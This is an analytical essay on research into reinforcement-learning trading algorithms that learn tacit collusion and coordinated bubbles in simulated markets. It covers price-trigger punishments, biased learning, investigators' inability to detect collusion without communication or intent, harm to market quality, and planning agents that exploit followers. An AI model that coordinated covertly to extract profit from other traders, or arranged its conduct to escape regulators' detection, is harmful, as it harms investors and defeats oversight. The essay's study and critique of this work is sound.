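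The punishment definition must also specify how effective the punishment has to be. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable in 36% of his simulations of two price-setting firms. A strict version would count only those runs as collusion. It might exclude even the quiet trading market, where the average punishment is too mild to deter the largest order when the asset's value is extreme.

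Another dispute is whether an outcome can be collusive when only one player holds back. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) argues that a reasonable definition of collusion must leave players some non-collusive strategy. An algorithm that learns its best response to demand that doesn't react to it behaves as a good algorithm would, so the paper concludes that an outcome in which all but one player does this can't be collusion.

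Suppose speculator B always orders 125 units and speculator A answers with its best reply. Together they earn more than two competitors would, so they count as a cartel under the profit definition. But B earns less than it would by competing, and A is only maximizing its own profit. This reasoning doesn't rule out collusion in the baseline noisy market. If both speculators order 146 units, each one's best reply would be 177, so neither is best-responding.

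### Brown's objection

The columnist Aaron Brown thinks "collusion" is the wrong word in all of these cases. In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in the Wharton paper's 44 pages. He writes that to collude is to have a secret agreement, with a connotation of wrongdoing, but according to the Wharton paper's abstract there is no "agreement, communication, or intent". He asks, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" and questions how there can be wrongdoing without intent.

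This is a fair point about ordinary English, and press coverage made the problem worse. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, writes of "price-fixing", although the market maker, not the speculators, sets the price in the simulation.

The objection that collusion requires an agreement is weaker as a point about economics. Green and Porter used the phrase "noncooperative collusion" in the title of their 1984 paper about firms that also had no agreement. Dou and colleagues were open about the legal position. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, quotes an early version of their paper as saying that informed traders can collude "even without explicit coordination that violates antitrust regulations".

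Goldstein had explained his view a few days before the column appeared, in an interview for the first version of Rogelberg's article. He said that he and his co-authors know exactly what is in the code and that nothing in it is about collusion, yet the algorithms learn to hold back over time. He said that thinking of collusion as the result of communication is "clearly not the way" when the traders are algorithms. This explains why an economist would want a definition that doesn't require agreement, but it doesn't show that the behavioural definition is right, and the risk-averse humans are a reason to doubt it.

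Brown's headline claims that the paper describes just how markets work. That fits the mechanism in the noisy market rather well, since traders who avoid large positions after bad losses are nothing new, and when several do so at once, they all get better prices. But the claim fits the quiet market badly, because profits there fell to the competitive level when Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the algorithms' state. Traders who were merely prudent would have kept holding back, since their caution wouldn't depend on being able to watch each other.

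### Would better algorithms compete?

A more economic objection, from research on pricing algorithms, is that high prices often come from poor learning. A literature review published by PYMNTS, a payments and technology news site, concludes that prices above the competitive level frequently arise from limitations in the algorithms' design, and that more sophisticated algorithms often learn to compete. An earlier review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), suggested that more exploration plausibly destabilises collusion, so better learning could make it harder in some cases. The blog post *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025) describes a result in which a large class of simple, "dumb" strategies also settles on high prices, without any threat.

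For over-pruning bias, the objection looks correct, since most of the extra profit disappears at a low enough forgetting rate. Lowering the rate slows training, but another remedy may slow it less. After each period, a speculator that knows its price impact can work out what every other order it could have placed would have earned.

Suppose that both speculators order 146 units and the noise traders buy 100. The order earns 31.5, and an order of 171 units would have earned 28.4. If the noise traders sell 100 instead, the order of 146 earns 89.9, and 171 would have earned 96.8. An algorithm that used such calculations to update its entries for every possible order would keep learning about the larger order without submitting it. A few unlucky periods couldn't rule that order out for good, and over time it would average 1.9 more than the smaller one. Dou and colleagues chose not to use methods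 that update every entry at once, because these rely on precise knowledge of the environment and go wrong if that knowledge is mistaken. But here the algorithm needs to know only its price impact, which trading firms routinely estimate.

Dou and colleagues argued in March 2025 that speculators are unlikely to switch to better algorithms. A firm that upgraded would make its rivals' strategies unprofitable, the rivals would upgrade too, and everyone would end up with minimal profits. This is a price-trigger argument applied to the choice of software instead of orders. It works only if firms notice when a rival upgrades, expect their own upgrade to provoke a response, and gain little from being ahead in the meantime. If firms did reason this way, the noisy market would meet the punishment definition of collusion after all, but the collusion would be between people rather than algorithms.

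The objection doesn't apply to price triggers. A trigger depends on having learned how today's order affects tomorrow's market, and longer memories made the speculators in the quiet market coordinate better and earn more. Frick's experiments support this. He used soft actor-critic algorithms, a more modern kind of reinforcement learning that can choose any price instead of picking one from a grid. They could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, whereas the trading sessions took at least 20 million. This comparison is loose because the trading sessions had to include a million periods without change. His firms faced demand with no randomness, so his market resembles the quiet one. But a rate of 36% means that better algorithms don't reliably collude there either.

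Better prediction might even help a price trigger work in a noisy market. *Algorithmic collusion* describes a model by O'Connor and Wilson in which firms cannot identify a cheat because they see neither their rivals' prices nor the shocks to demand. When AI predicts the shocks perfectly, the effects on collusion are mixed. Speculators who could predict the noise traders' orders would likewise see each other's trades more clearly. But price triggers dominate the simulations only up to a noise level of about 2.7. To reduce the noise from 100 to that level, the speculators would have to explain 99.9% of the variance in the noise traders' orders.

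So "collusion" is a reasonable name for what happens in the quiet market, if one accepts that collusion can be tacit. "Biased learning" better describes the noisy market, where the traders are making the same mistake at the same time. The difference doesn't matter to the people on the other side of their trades, but it matters to a regulator, because better learning could cure the bias in the noisy market and might strengthen the trigger in the quiet one.

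### What an investigator would find

Regulators look for communication because they think people can hardly sustain collusion without it. Dou and colleagues cite case studies and laboratory experiments with human subjects in support of this view. Algorithms have no such communication for regulators to find. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) that they "definitely are not having drinks with each other". In the quiet market, the only link between the speculators is a price that everyone can see, and in the noisy market they don't use even the price.

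A search for intent would fail too. An investigator who read every line of code would find two programs, each written to maximise its own profit, which is what competitors are supposed to do. The firms' engineers could truthfully say they had never planned anything else.

Michael Clements of the US Government Accountability Office told Rogelberg that regulators have so far managed to apply existing rules to AI, and that the rules for a lending decision are the same whether it is made with AI or with pencil and paper. But lending is an easier case because an examiner can judge the decision itself. A rule against agreements concerns how traders reached their decisions, so the same set of orders can be illegal if the traders arranged it over the phone and legal if they acted independently.

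An investigator could instead test behaviour by feeding a trained algorithm an unusual price and checking whether its next order grows, much as Dou and colleagues did. This test could expose a price trigger, but it would find nothing in the noisy market. There, the investigator would have to show that the firm's orders were smaller than the most profitable ones. The firm could answer that it dislikes risk, and the investigator could not disprove this from its trading records alone.

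US law may have room for a rule that doesn't depend on agreement. In an interview with The Capitol Forum (2021), Brendan Ballou, a Justice Department attorney speaking for himself, recalled that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had brought a few cases that resembled tacit collusion. He said courts rejected them because of problems with the individual cases, not because the FTC lacked authority. One court asked the agency for guidance on what counts as an unfair method of competition. Ballou suggested that the FTC write a rule.

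Goldstein raised the question with central bankers at the European Central Bank's 2026 forum in Sintra, Portugal. In the accompanying paper, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, he argues that because algorithms can reach collusive outcomes without communication or intent, the results may call for "a change in the regulatory paradigm". He thinks the case for change is even stronger when algorithms learn to manipulate prices. He doesn't propose a specific rule or say what evidence should replace evidence of communication.

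In an undated Wharton interview with Goldstein and Dou, Goldstein lists factors that raise the capacity for collusion and that regulators might influence, including the concentration of AI technology, monopolies over data, the similarity of algorithms and the level of noise trading risk. Noise trading risk would be awkward to regulate, because cutting noise from 100 to 20 should weaken the learning bias, but cutting it much further would make prices clear enough for the speculators to detect and punish departures from collusion.

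## What prices and liquidity lose, and who pays

Investors on the other side of the speculators' trades lose the same amount whether or not a court would call the cautious trading collusion. Cautious trading also affects people who use prices as information, because it pushes the price less far towards the asset's true value. Dou and colleagues conclude that more collusion makes prices less informative, lowers liquidity and increases mispricing, whether the collusion comes from price triggers or over-pruning bias. In his 2026 slides for the ECB forum, Goldstein lists less informative prices and lower liquidity as harm to market quality.

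Dou and colleagues chart these effects mostly relative to the perfect cartel, but their formulas can also be used to calculate how much worse the market becomes than under competition.

### Three measures of market quality

Let $X$ be the speculators' combined order, $u$ the noise traders' order and $m$ the market maker's position. Dou and colleagues define price informativeness, liquidity and mispricing as

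$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\operatorname{var}(X)}{\operatorname{var}(u)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \left[\frac{\partial |m|}{\partial u}\right]^{-1}, \qquad \mathcal{E} = \bigl|\,E[p \mid v] - v\,\bigr|$$

Price informativeness is the ratio of the variation in order flow that comes from information to the variation that comes from noise. At a value of 3, information accounts for three quarters of the total variation. Liquidity is high if the market maker's position hardly changes when noise traders buy or sell another unit. Mispricing is the distance between the asset's true value and its price, after averaging out the noise traders' effect on the price.

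In the baseline market, where the information-insensitive investors keep price impact $\lambda$ at 0.002, a single number $s$ determines most of this. Suppose the speculators' combined order moves the expected price a share $s$ of the way from the asset's average value to its true value. The order is then $s(v-\bar v)/\lambda$, mispricing is $(1-s)\,|v-\bar v|$, and the speculators' combined expected profit is

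$$\frac{s\,(1-s)\,(v-\bar v)^2}{\lambda}$$

With two speculators, $s$ is $2/3$ if they compete and $1/2$ if they form a perfect cartel. At a normalised profit $\Delta$ of 0.75, each orders 146 units and $s$ is 0.583. The table shows the calculated outcomes. The combined order and mispricing are for an asset worth 1 above average, informativeness is for the noisy market ($\sigma_u = 100$), and profit is averaged over all asset values.

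| | Competition | $\Delta$ = 0.75 | Perfect cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined order (units) | 333 | 292 | 250 |
| Share of the way to the true value | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| Mispricing | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.500 |
| Price informativeness | 9.8 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Speculators' combined profit | 97.8 | 106.9 | 110.0 |

At $\Delta = 0.75$, the speculators earn about 9% more than they would if they competed, mispricing is 25% higher, and price informativeness is 23% lower. The damage to prices is larger than the gain in profit because profit is nearly flat around the cartel's order, while mispricing rises by the same amount for every unit the speculators hold back. A perfect cartel would earn them only another 3%, but mispricing would rise by a further 20%.

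These figures assume that the speculators always trade with the same aggressiveness. If their combined order varies from one state to another, the variation reduces profit, so a $\Delta$ of 0.75 requires smaller orders on average, which raises mispricing somewhat. Price wars, in which speculators punish each other, bring the price closer to the true value, but they are too rare to matter under the parameters that Dou and colleagues fitted to the quiet market.

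### A wrong price can still be informative

Mispricing and price informativeness measure different things, and in the quiet market ($\sigma_u = 0.1$) one cannot be inferred from the other. Informativeness there is about 9.8 million under competition and 7.5 million at $\Delta = 0.75$, again a fall of 23%, but almost no noise remains in the order flow in either case. Someone who knew how aggressively the speculators trade could work out the asset's value from the price to within about 0.0003.

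The market maker can infer almost exactly what the asset is worth from its records, but it still sets a price 0.417 away from that value because, at $\xi = 500$, it puts almost all the weight on keeping its inventory small. The mispricing therefore doesn't show that the market lacks information. When the speculators collude, people who treat the price as the asset's value will be less accurate, but people who can infer the value from the price lose almost no accuracy.

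In the noisy market, some information disappears, and no one can recover it from the order flow or the price. The best linear estimate of the asset's value from the order flow leaves 9.3% of the original variance unexplained if the speculators compete, 11.8% at $\Delta = 0.75$ and 15.4% under a perfect cartel.

The official mispricing measure also understates how wrong prices usually are in that market, because it averages out the noise. A typical noise order moves the price by 0.2. With this effect included, the typical pricing error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.37 under competition and 0.44 at $\Delta = 0.75$. Collusion raises the typical error by 18%, compared with 25% for the official measure, because noise traders cause part of the error whatever the speculators do.

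### Does liquidity fall?

A market is usually called liquid if people can trade in it without moving the price much. In Kyle's model, the natural measure of liquidity is $1/\lambda$, the number of shares it takes to move the price by one dollar. By that measure, collusion barely affects liquidity in the baseline market. In the quiet market, going from competition to $\Delta = 0.75$ raises price impact by only about nine parts in a hundred million, because the information-insensitive investors keep price impact very close to $1/\xi$.

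Dou and colleagues instead look at the market maker's inventory. Since the information-insensitive investors trade $-\xi\lambda y$ units when the order flow is $y$, the market maker takes $-(1-\xi\lambda)\,y$. Inserting the pricing rule gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\xi^2 + \theta}{\theta\,|1 - \xi\gamma|}$$

where $\gamma$ is the slope of the best estimate of the asset's value given the order flow. When speculators trade more cautiously, each unit of order flow reflects a larger piece of news, so $\gamma$ rises. In the quiet market, $|1-\xi\gamma|$ is 0.5 under competition, 0.71 at $\Delta = 0.75$ and 1 for a perfect cartel. Liquidity therefore falls by 30% when competitors begin to collude at that level, and by about the same percentage in the noisy market.

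The quantities behind this are tiny, however. If noise traders buy a million more units in the quiet market, the market maker's position changes by 0.20 units under competition and by 0.29 units at $\Delta = 0.75$. The information-insensitive investors absorb the rest. Noise traders would not notice the difference, since they pay the same price impact as before.

The measure also adds little to what mispricing already shows. In the quiet market it is proportional to $s/(1-s)$, so anyone who knows the mispricing can calculate it. As $\xi$ approaches zero and the pricing rule approaches Kyle's, liquidity in the usual sense does depend on collusion, but the market maker has to absorb every order in full, so $\mathcal{L}$ equals 1 however the speculators trade.

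With enough noise trading, the cartel's market is more liquid than the competitive one, as measured by $\mathcal{L}$. The measure becomes infinite when the price that balances buyers and sellers is also the best estimate of the asset's value, because the market maker then holds nothing. With two speculators, this happens at a noise trading risk $\sigma_u$ of about 221 if they compete and about 235 if they form a cartel. At $\sigma_u = 250$, the cartel's market is a third more liquid. The main experiments stop at a $\sigma_u$ of about 148, where the competitive market is still more liquid. For biased learning, Dou and colleagues prove their liquidity result only for sufficiently large $\xi$, so the proof does not rule out such reversals.

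So collusion lowers liquidity in the baseline market only in an unusual sense, because it does not make trading more expensive, at least for noise traders.

### The same restraint in Kyle's market

In Kyle's own market, price impact rises when speculators trade less on the same news. The next table applies the one-round model's formulas to two speculators, again with $\sigma_v$ = 10 dollars and $\sigma_u$ = 1,000 shares.

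| | Competition | $\Delta$ = 0.75 | Perfect cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty left after trading | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Price informativeness | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Price impact (cents per share) | 0.471 | 0.493 | 0.500 |
| Noise traders' average loss (dollars) | 4,714 | 4,929 | 5,000 |

With a cartel of two, half of the uncertainty about the asset remains, compared with a third under competition, and the noise traders lose about 6% more. As in the baseline market, the effect on prices is much larger than the transfer of money, which here comes entirely from the noise traders.

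These results apply to speculators who trade at the stated levels, however they came to do so. They do not establish whether learning algorithms would reach those levels in Kyle's market.

### Who loses money

Trading profits in the simulated market add up to zero, so someone else loses whatever the speculators gain. As in Kyle's model, the noise traders lose $\lambda\sigma_u^2$ on average. The speculators' orders don't enter this formula, because they are unrelated to the noise traders' orders and are as likely to improve the noise traders' price as to worsen it.

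At $\xi = 500$, the information-insensitive investors take the other side of practically every trade, so their net loss is the speculators' combined profit minus the noise traders' loss, $\lambda\sigma_u^2$. Dou and colleagues report the first three columns of profits and losses in the table, and the last column is calculated.

| $\sigma_u$ | Two speculators | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders | Information-insensitive investors if the speculators competed |
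|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +108 | −108 | about 0 | −98 |
| 100 | +108 | −88 | −20 | −78 |
| 250 | +109 | +16 | −125 | +27 |

The formula $\lambda\sigma_u^2$ gives noise traders' losses of 0.00002, 20 and 125, which match the reported figures. Noise traders would lose the same amounts if the speculators competed. The extra profit from collusion, about 10 per period, therefore comes entirely from the information-insensitive investors.

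Suppose an asset is worth 1 above average and the noise traders' orders happen to be zero. If the speculators compete, the information-insensitive investors sell them 333 units and lose 0.333 on each, or 111 in all. At $\Delta = 0.75$ they sell only 292 units but lose 0.417 on each, so their total loss rises to about 122. For a pension fund that buys the asset as a hedge, a trading loss may be a reasonable price for protection, but that protection has no value in the model.

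At $\sigma_u = 250$, the information-insensitive investors make money. Suppose the asset is again worth 1 above average and the speculators buy 292 units, but the noise traders sell 400. The price falls to 0.216 below average, and the information-insensitive investors buy 108 units because the asset looks cheap. They earn 1.216 on each, about 131 in total. They trade against price movements, so they profit when noise moves the price and lose when information does. Dou and colleagues link this to empirical work by Chen, Peng and Zhou (2024), who find that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from the sentiment of retail investors using technical analysis, and that such investors may also profit in noisy markets.

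The simulated gain does not depend on AI, though. It follows from the pricing rule and would be larger if the speculators competed. The information-insensitive investors break even at a noise level of about 221 under competition and 231 at $\Delta = 0.75$. At $\sigma_u = 250$ they profit in both cases, but collusion reduces their profit by about 40%, a loss they have little reason to suspect because they are still making money.

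### An account that doesn't balance

In the July 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues attribute the whole loss of 1.08 to the noise traders. This doesn't match the earlier calculation for $\xi = 5$ and $\sigma_u = 2$, in which the noise traders lose 0.8 and the information-insensitive investors lose 0.28.

In the March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues gave the noise traders' loss as 0.8, which left the speculators' combined gain 0.28 larger than the reported losses. They later raised the noise traders' loss to 1.08, most likely to make the gains and losses balance.

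Under competition, the speculators in this market would earn about 0.98, with noise traders losing 0.8 and information-insensitive investors losing only 0.18. Collusion raises the investors' loss by more than half, to 0.28, while the noise traders still lose 0.8. So even in the case that Dou and colleagues present as exploitation of noise traders, the extra profit comes from the information-insensitive investors, as it does in the other cases. This would change only if $\xi$ were low enough for the market maker's pricing to follow Kyle's model, because the speculators' caution would then raise the price impact that noise traders pay.

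### More speculators

Dou and colleagues repeated their baseline experiments with two to nine informed speculators. In the quiet market, $\Delta$ falls as speculators are added once there are at least four. In the noisy market, it falls over the whole range. In both markets, mispricing falls, and informativeness and liquidity rise relative to those under a perfect cartel of the same size.

Collusion through price triggers is harder to sustain in a larger group because each member gains more by deviating. A speculator that switches to the largest order on its grid raises its current profit by about 12% in a perfect cartel of two and by about 70% in a perfect cartel of nine. In the larger cartel, its own share of the total order is small, so the other eight members bear most of the loss from the worse price.

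Over-pruning bias weakens for a different reason. With $I$ speculators, the formula for a trader who overrates the danger of noise becomes

$$\chi = \frac{1}{(I+1)\lambda + \varsigma\sigma_u^2}$$

where $\varsigma$ is the strength of the bias. As $I$ grows, the first term in the denominator grows and the second does not, so competition increasingly determines the order. The table keeps $\varsigma$ at the value that produces a $\Delta$ of 0.75 for two speculators in the noisy market. Actual algorithms need not have the same bias in groups of every size, so these are predictions of the formula rather than simulation results. Mispricing is for an asset worth 1 above average, and the last column is the increase in the information-insensitive investors' average loss compared with competition.

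| Speculators | $\Delta$ | Mispricing under competition | Mispricing with the bias | Increase in mispricing | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 25% | 9 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.323 | 29% | 14 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.167 | 0.222 | 33% | 15 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.100 | 0.137 | 37% | 12 |

The direction of $\Delta$ matches the simulations, but a $\Delta$ of 0.18 with nine speculators corresponds to more harm, by either measure, than a $\Delta$ of 0.75 with two. Competition between nine speculators would have removed most of the mispricing and most of the profit, so even a small departure from competition is large relative to what would have remained. A regulator who looked only at $\Delta$ would conclude that the problem had mostly gone away.

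The reported fall in mispricing is also weak evidence that collusion becomes harder in larger groups. Adding speculators moves the competitive price closer to the true value, so mispricing can fall even as the speculators become better at colluding. Nine speculators would produce less mispricing than two with $\Delta = 0.75$ unless the nine had a $\Delta$ above 0.95.

In March 2025, Dou and colleagues wrote that $\Delta$ rises with the number of speculators in the noisy market, and in July that it falls. In both drafts they describe the result as consistent with the same proposition, which predicts a fall, so the March wording was probably a slip. The direction matters because it bears on whether speculators in the noisy market have learned caution at all. If they chose their orders at random from the permitted grid, $\Delta$ would rise slightly, from 0.68 with two speculators to about 0.73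 with nine, so a clear fall would count against that explanation.

Patience affects prices as the two mechanisms imply. When Dou and colleagues raised the discount factor in the quiet market, $\Delta$ and mispricing rose, while informativeness and liquidity fell. In the noisy market, raising it had little effect on any of these measures.

### Would larger profits pay for more research?

The calculations so far take the speculators' information as given, as Dou and colleagues do. But research costs money, and if cautious trading makes information more profitable, firms might gather more of it. Prices could then be more accurate even though they reflect a smaller share of what the speculators know.

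The argument goes back to Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), who showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices can't fully reflect costly information. If they did, anyone could learn it for free by looking at the price, and nobody would pay to find it out. Prices have to stay somewhat inaccurate for research to be profitable. In the March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues cite two later papers with the same tension. In Stambaugh's (2020) model, every fund manager's profits fall if many of them become skilled, because they correct prices more strongly. Dugast and Foucault (2024) find that cheaper information or new datasets can reduce managers' average performance by making prices more informative.

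Research is profitable in the baseline market without collusion. Two competing speculators together earn about 98 per period even in the quiet market, where the price reveals the asset's value almost perfectly to anyone who can decode it. The baseline market largely lacks the problem that Grossman and Stiglitz described, in which uninformed traders learn from the price and compete away the reward for research. Here, only the market maker draws inferences from the order flow, and at $\xi = 500$ it hardly uses them.

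It can still affect how many firms do research. Suppose learning the asset's value costs each firm a fixed amount per period, and firms enter until the next one would lose money. A lone speculator earns 110. With two speculators, each earns 48.9 if they compete and 53.5 at $\Delta = 0.75$. With three, each earns 27.5 if they compete and 34.4 at $\Delta = 0.75$. The table shows how many firms enter and the resulting mispricing for an asset worth 1 above average.

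| Cost of research per firm | Competition: firms | Competition: mispricing | $\Delta$ = 0.75: firms | $\Delta$ = 0.75: mispricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53.5 to 110 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 48.9 to 53.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 2 | 0.417 |
| 34.4 to 48.9 | 2 | 0.333 | 2 | 0.417 |
| 27.5 to 34.4 | 2 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.375 |

The objection holds in the second row, where the prospect of collusion attracts a second informed firm that would not have entered under competition, and mispricing falls. But this happens only over a narrow range of costs. In the fourth row, collusion also attracts an additional firm, but three colluding firms leave more mispricing than two competing ones. At any lower cost, collusion at this level makes prices less accurate, because mispricing under collusion never falls below 0.25 however many firms enter, and three competing firms are enough to reach that figure.

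Firms could also respond by doing better research. Suppose both speculators learn only part of what determines the asset's value, and this part accounts for a fraction $k$ of its variance. Their profits are proportional to $k$, so at $\Delta = 0.75$ each increase in $k$ earns them 9% more than it would under competition. They would have to raise $k$ by 14% to bring mispricing back to its competitive level, or by 8% to do the same for the average squared pricing error. If research responds strongly to the higher return, it could therefore offset the damage to prices, provided the firms don't already know nearly everything that determines the value. This is much less plausible in Kyle's market, where a perfect cartel of two earns only 6% more but would have to raise $k$ by a third for prices to be as informative as before.

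But the larger reward depends on these calculations' assumption that both firms learn the same things. If one firm discovers something its rival doesn't know, it already has a monopoly on that information. Its best order moves the price halfway, and it earns the lone speculator's profit on the discovery whether or not the two firms restrain their trading on other information. Collusion raises the return only on information that at least two firms have, so it rewards duplicated research.

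A price trigger might discourage original research. A speculator who trades on a new discovery moves the price further than its rival expects from the information they share. The rival can't tell whether the speculator has new information or is just placing an unusually large order on the old information, and may respond by trading aggressively. The simulations can't show whether this happens, because every speculator in them knows the asset's value exactly. Giving each algorithm its own signal, and charging it for a more accurate one, would test both parts of the objection.

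## Algorithms that plan ahead and move prices together

In the simulations so far, every asset expires at the end of its period, so no speculator can buy at one price and sell later at another. Real shares and bonds last longer, which makes a different kind of coordination possible. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a working paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2026), studies speculators who together push an asset's price above its value and then sell to the people who followed them in buying. Goldstein describes both this paper and the earlier one as works in progress.

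### A market with followers

The two new groups of investors are positive-feedback investors and arbitrageurs. Positive-feedback investors, or followers, buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen, unlike the information-insensitive investors, who sold when the price was high. Arbitrageurs know roughly what the asset is worth and trade against mispricing, but they have limited capital. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) surveys the costs that keep such traders from eliminating mispricing. If arbitrageurs had unlimited capital, they would sell until the price fell back to the asset's value, and there would be no bubble to profit from.

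A small example shows how these groups interact. It is much simpler than the model in Dou et al. and uses different numbers. An asset's value rises from $100 to $110, and three rounds of trading follow.

- In every round, the arbitrageurs hold a short position of 100 shares for each dollar by which the price exceeds 110.
- In round 2, the followers buy 50 shares for each dollar by which the price rose in round 1.
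- In round 3, the price returns to 110 and everyone settles up.

Without speculators, the price rises to 110 in round 1. The followers then buy 500 shares, pushing the price to 115, and lose 5 dollars on each share when the price falls back.

If two speculators who understand all this join the market and act as a cartel, their most profitable plan is to buy 429 shares between them in round 1. This raises the price to 114.29, so the followers buy 714 shares instead of 500. The speculators sell 571 shares, more than they own, into that demand at 115.71 and buy back the difference in round 3 at 110.

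| | Round 1 price | Round 2 price | Speculators' combined profit | Followers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speculators | 110.00 | 115.00 | none | 2,500 |
| Two competing speculators | 111.67 | 112.50 | 972 | 1,458 |
| Two speculators as a cartel | 114.29 | 115.71 | 1,429 | 4,082 |

Competing speculators also buy ahead of the followers, but only 167 shares. Each then tries to sell at the peak before the other's sales bring the price down, and together they sell 500. Their rivalry shrinks the bubble, and the followers lose less than they would with no speculators. The followers lose nearly three times as much under the cartel as under competition. The arbitrageurs profit too, since they are short when the price falls.

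Speculators who buy together ahead of a crowd aren't necessarily colluding, because competitors do it too. The cartel buys more at the start than competitors do, and then meets a smaller share of the followers' demand at the top, 80% compared with 86%.

The same plan works in reverse after bad news. Speculators sell together, followers sell after them, and the speculators buy back below the asset's value. Dou and his co-authors call this a negative bubble.

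### Two obstacles to keeping the plan

In the first paper, speculators who held back had to resist the same temptation every period. A planned bubble has stages, and Dou and his co-authors identify one obstacle at its start and a different one at its end.

Once a large bubble has formed, each cartel member has a reason to sell more than it had planned, a problem called time inconsistency. In the example, each member is supposed to sell 286 shares in round 2. If one sells 429 instead, the price is 114.29 rather than 115.71, and that speculator earns 918 dollars instead of 714, while the other earns only 306. A speculator who expects this from its partner has less reason to buy in round 1.

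The other obstacle is that a speculator can do little to punish a partner who deviates when the bubble is small, because there is little profit to take away. Suppose one speculator buys only 65 shares in round 1, instead of the 214 that cooperation requires, and lets its partner pay for pushing up the price. The partner sees that the price is too low and responds by competing in round 2, so each sells whatever amount is best for itself. The free rider still earns 757 dollars, more than the 714 it would have earned by cooperating.

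Any effective threat therefore has to come from later cycles. If the two speculators stop cooperating for good, each loses 228 dollars in every later cycle. Overselling in round 2 gains a speculator 204 dollars. At the first paper's discount factor of 0.95, the threatened loss deters this if a new opportunity arises at least every 14 periods and the partner always notices the overselling.

According to Dou and his co-authors, the trained algorithms solve these problems with "compounded price-trigger rules". Goldstein adds that the mechanism resembles the price triggers of the first paper, but that more is needed to sustain it because the behaviour is more complex. A single threshold wouldn't be enough in the example. During the build-up, a price that is too low suggests that someone hasn't bought their share, but near the peak it suggests that someone is selling too much. A speculator has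 to know how far along the cycle is to tell what the price should be, and may have to remember a failed cycle when the next one starts.

### From reacting to planning

The first paper's algorithms accounted for future profits in their Q-values, but they could not predict the next state and could learn what an order was worth only by submitting it. Goldstein calls this "reactive Q-learning".

Goldstein calls the more advanced version "AI planning" or "coupled Q-learning", and says it gives the algorithm some structure for anticipating events. Dou and his co-authors describe reinforcement learning with "explicit planning modules", which work out how current actions shape later states that affect profit. Goldstein explains the method in words and gives no update rule.

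A well-known way to combine Q-learning with planning is Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. It is a useful guide to what planning adds, though coupled Q-learning may connect the parts differently. A Dyna algorithm trades and updates its table as before, but it also records what happened and builds a model that predicts the profit $\hat\pi$ and the next state $\hat s'$ for each order. Between real trades, it picks states and orders it has already experienced and updates their entries from the model's predictions:

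$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,x) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,x) + \alpha\,\Bigl[\hat\pi(s,x) + \rho\,\max_{x'} Q_{\text{old}}(\hat s',x')\Bigr]$$

This is the earlier one-step rule with predictions in place of experience. The forgetting rate $\alpha$ and the discount factor $\rho$ have the same meaning as before. If the algorithm makes 50 such updates after every real trade, it gets 51 updates from each trading period instead of one.

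The difference matters for a bubble because the costs come before the profits. In the example, a cartel member pays 4.29 dollars more than the asset is worth for each share it buys in round 1. A reactive algorithm can't learn that this purchase is worthwhile until its entries for the following round reflect the profit from selling. Even then, each visit moves the entry for the purchase only 1% of the way toward the new estimate. The speculators must also happen to buy together often enough for either to learn this, while exploration is fading. An algorithm with a model can combine the steps. Once it has learned that a price rise brings in followers and that selling to them is profitable, it can work out that causing the rise is worthwhile without repeating the whole cycle thousands of times.

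Planning therefore changes how quickly an algorithm connects a purchase with a later sale. It doesn't make the algorithm more patient or give it a way to reach an agreement. The algorithm's model includes rivals only as part of the market. If a rival usually buys when the price starts to rise, the model comes to predict that a rise leads to a further rise, and the algorithm can plan using that prediction without representing the rival separately.

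### What the simulations found

Dou and his co-authors trained planning algorithms as speculators in their market. They report that the algorithms learn on their own to create bubbles together, without communication or shared intent. When feedback trading is strong, the algorithms settle on strategies that create bubbles, exploit the followers and make the market much more fragile.

Goldstein charts the speculators' trades and the price over a typical cycle. When the asset's value rises, the speculators buy so much that the price climbs above the new value. They then sell down their positions, and the price converges to the value. They profit at the followers' expense both as the price rises and as it falls. In his slides, Goldstein calls the second half of the cycle a "crash-like reversal" and lists higher price volatility among the consequences.

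In the charts, Goldstein compares the planning algorithms with non-collusive trading and reactive Q-learning, and reports that they behave differently from both. These differences suggest that the bubble depends on planning and is not just the result of competing speculators anticipating a crowd. He gives no figures for profits or volatility, so the comparison shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

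The forced-deviation experiment from the first paper would be a good test of the compounded triggers. An experimenter could make one speculator sell early in a settled market and watch the next few cycles. If its partner buys less at the start of the next bubble, the threat of punishment is real. If the partner carries on as before, the algorithms have learned to profit from the followers' demand, and something other than punishment stops them from selling too soon.

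The three authors also describe a case in which coordination can help. Their study of AI arbitrageurs who receive noisy signals is listed in the programme for *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026), an American Economic Association conference session held in January. In the market they study, a bubble can persist because arbitrageurs fail to act together against it. If they learn to coordinate, they can correct the price, but they can also learn to ride the bubble together and get out in time. Which outcome dominates "depends critically on the market environment", so more coordination among AI traders doesn't necessarily make prices less stable.

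### Too little trading and too much

On good news, the cautious speculators in the first paper trade too little, so the price stops short of the asset's value. At a normalised profit of 0.75, the price moves 58% of the way from its starting level to that value. The planning speculators trade too much and then reverse their trades, so the price overshoots before falling back. In the three-round example, the cartel's price peaks at 157% of the distance.

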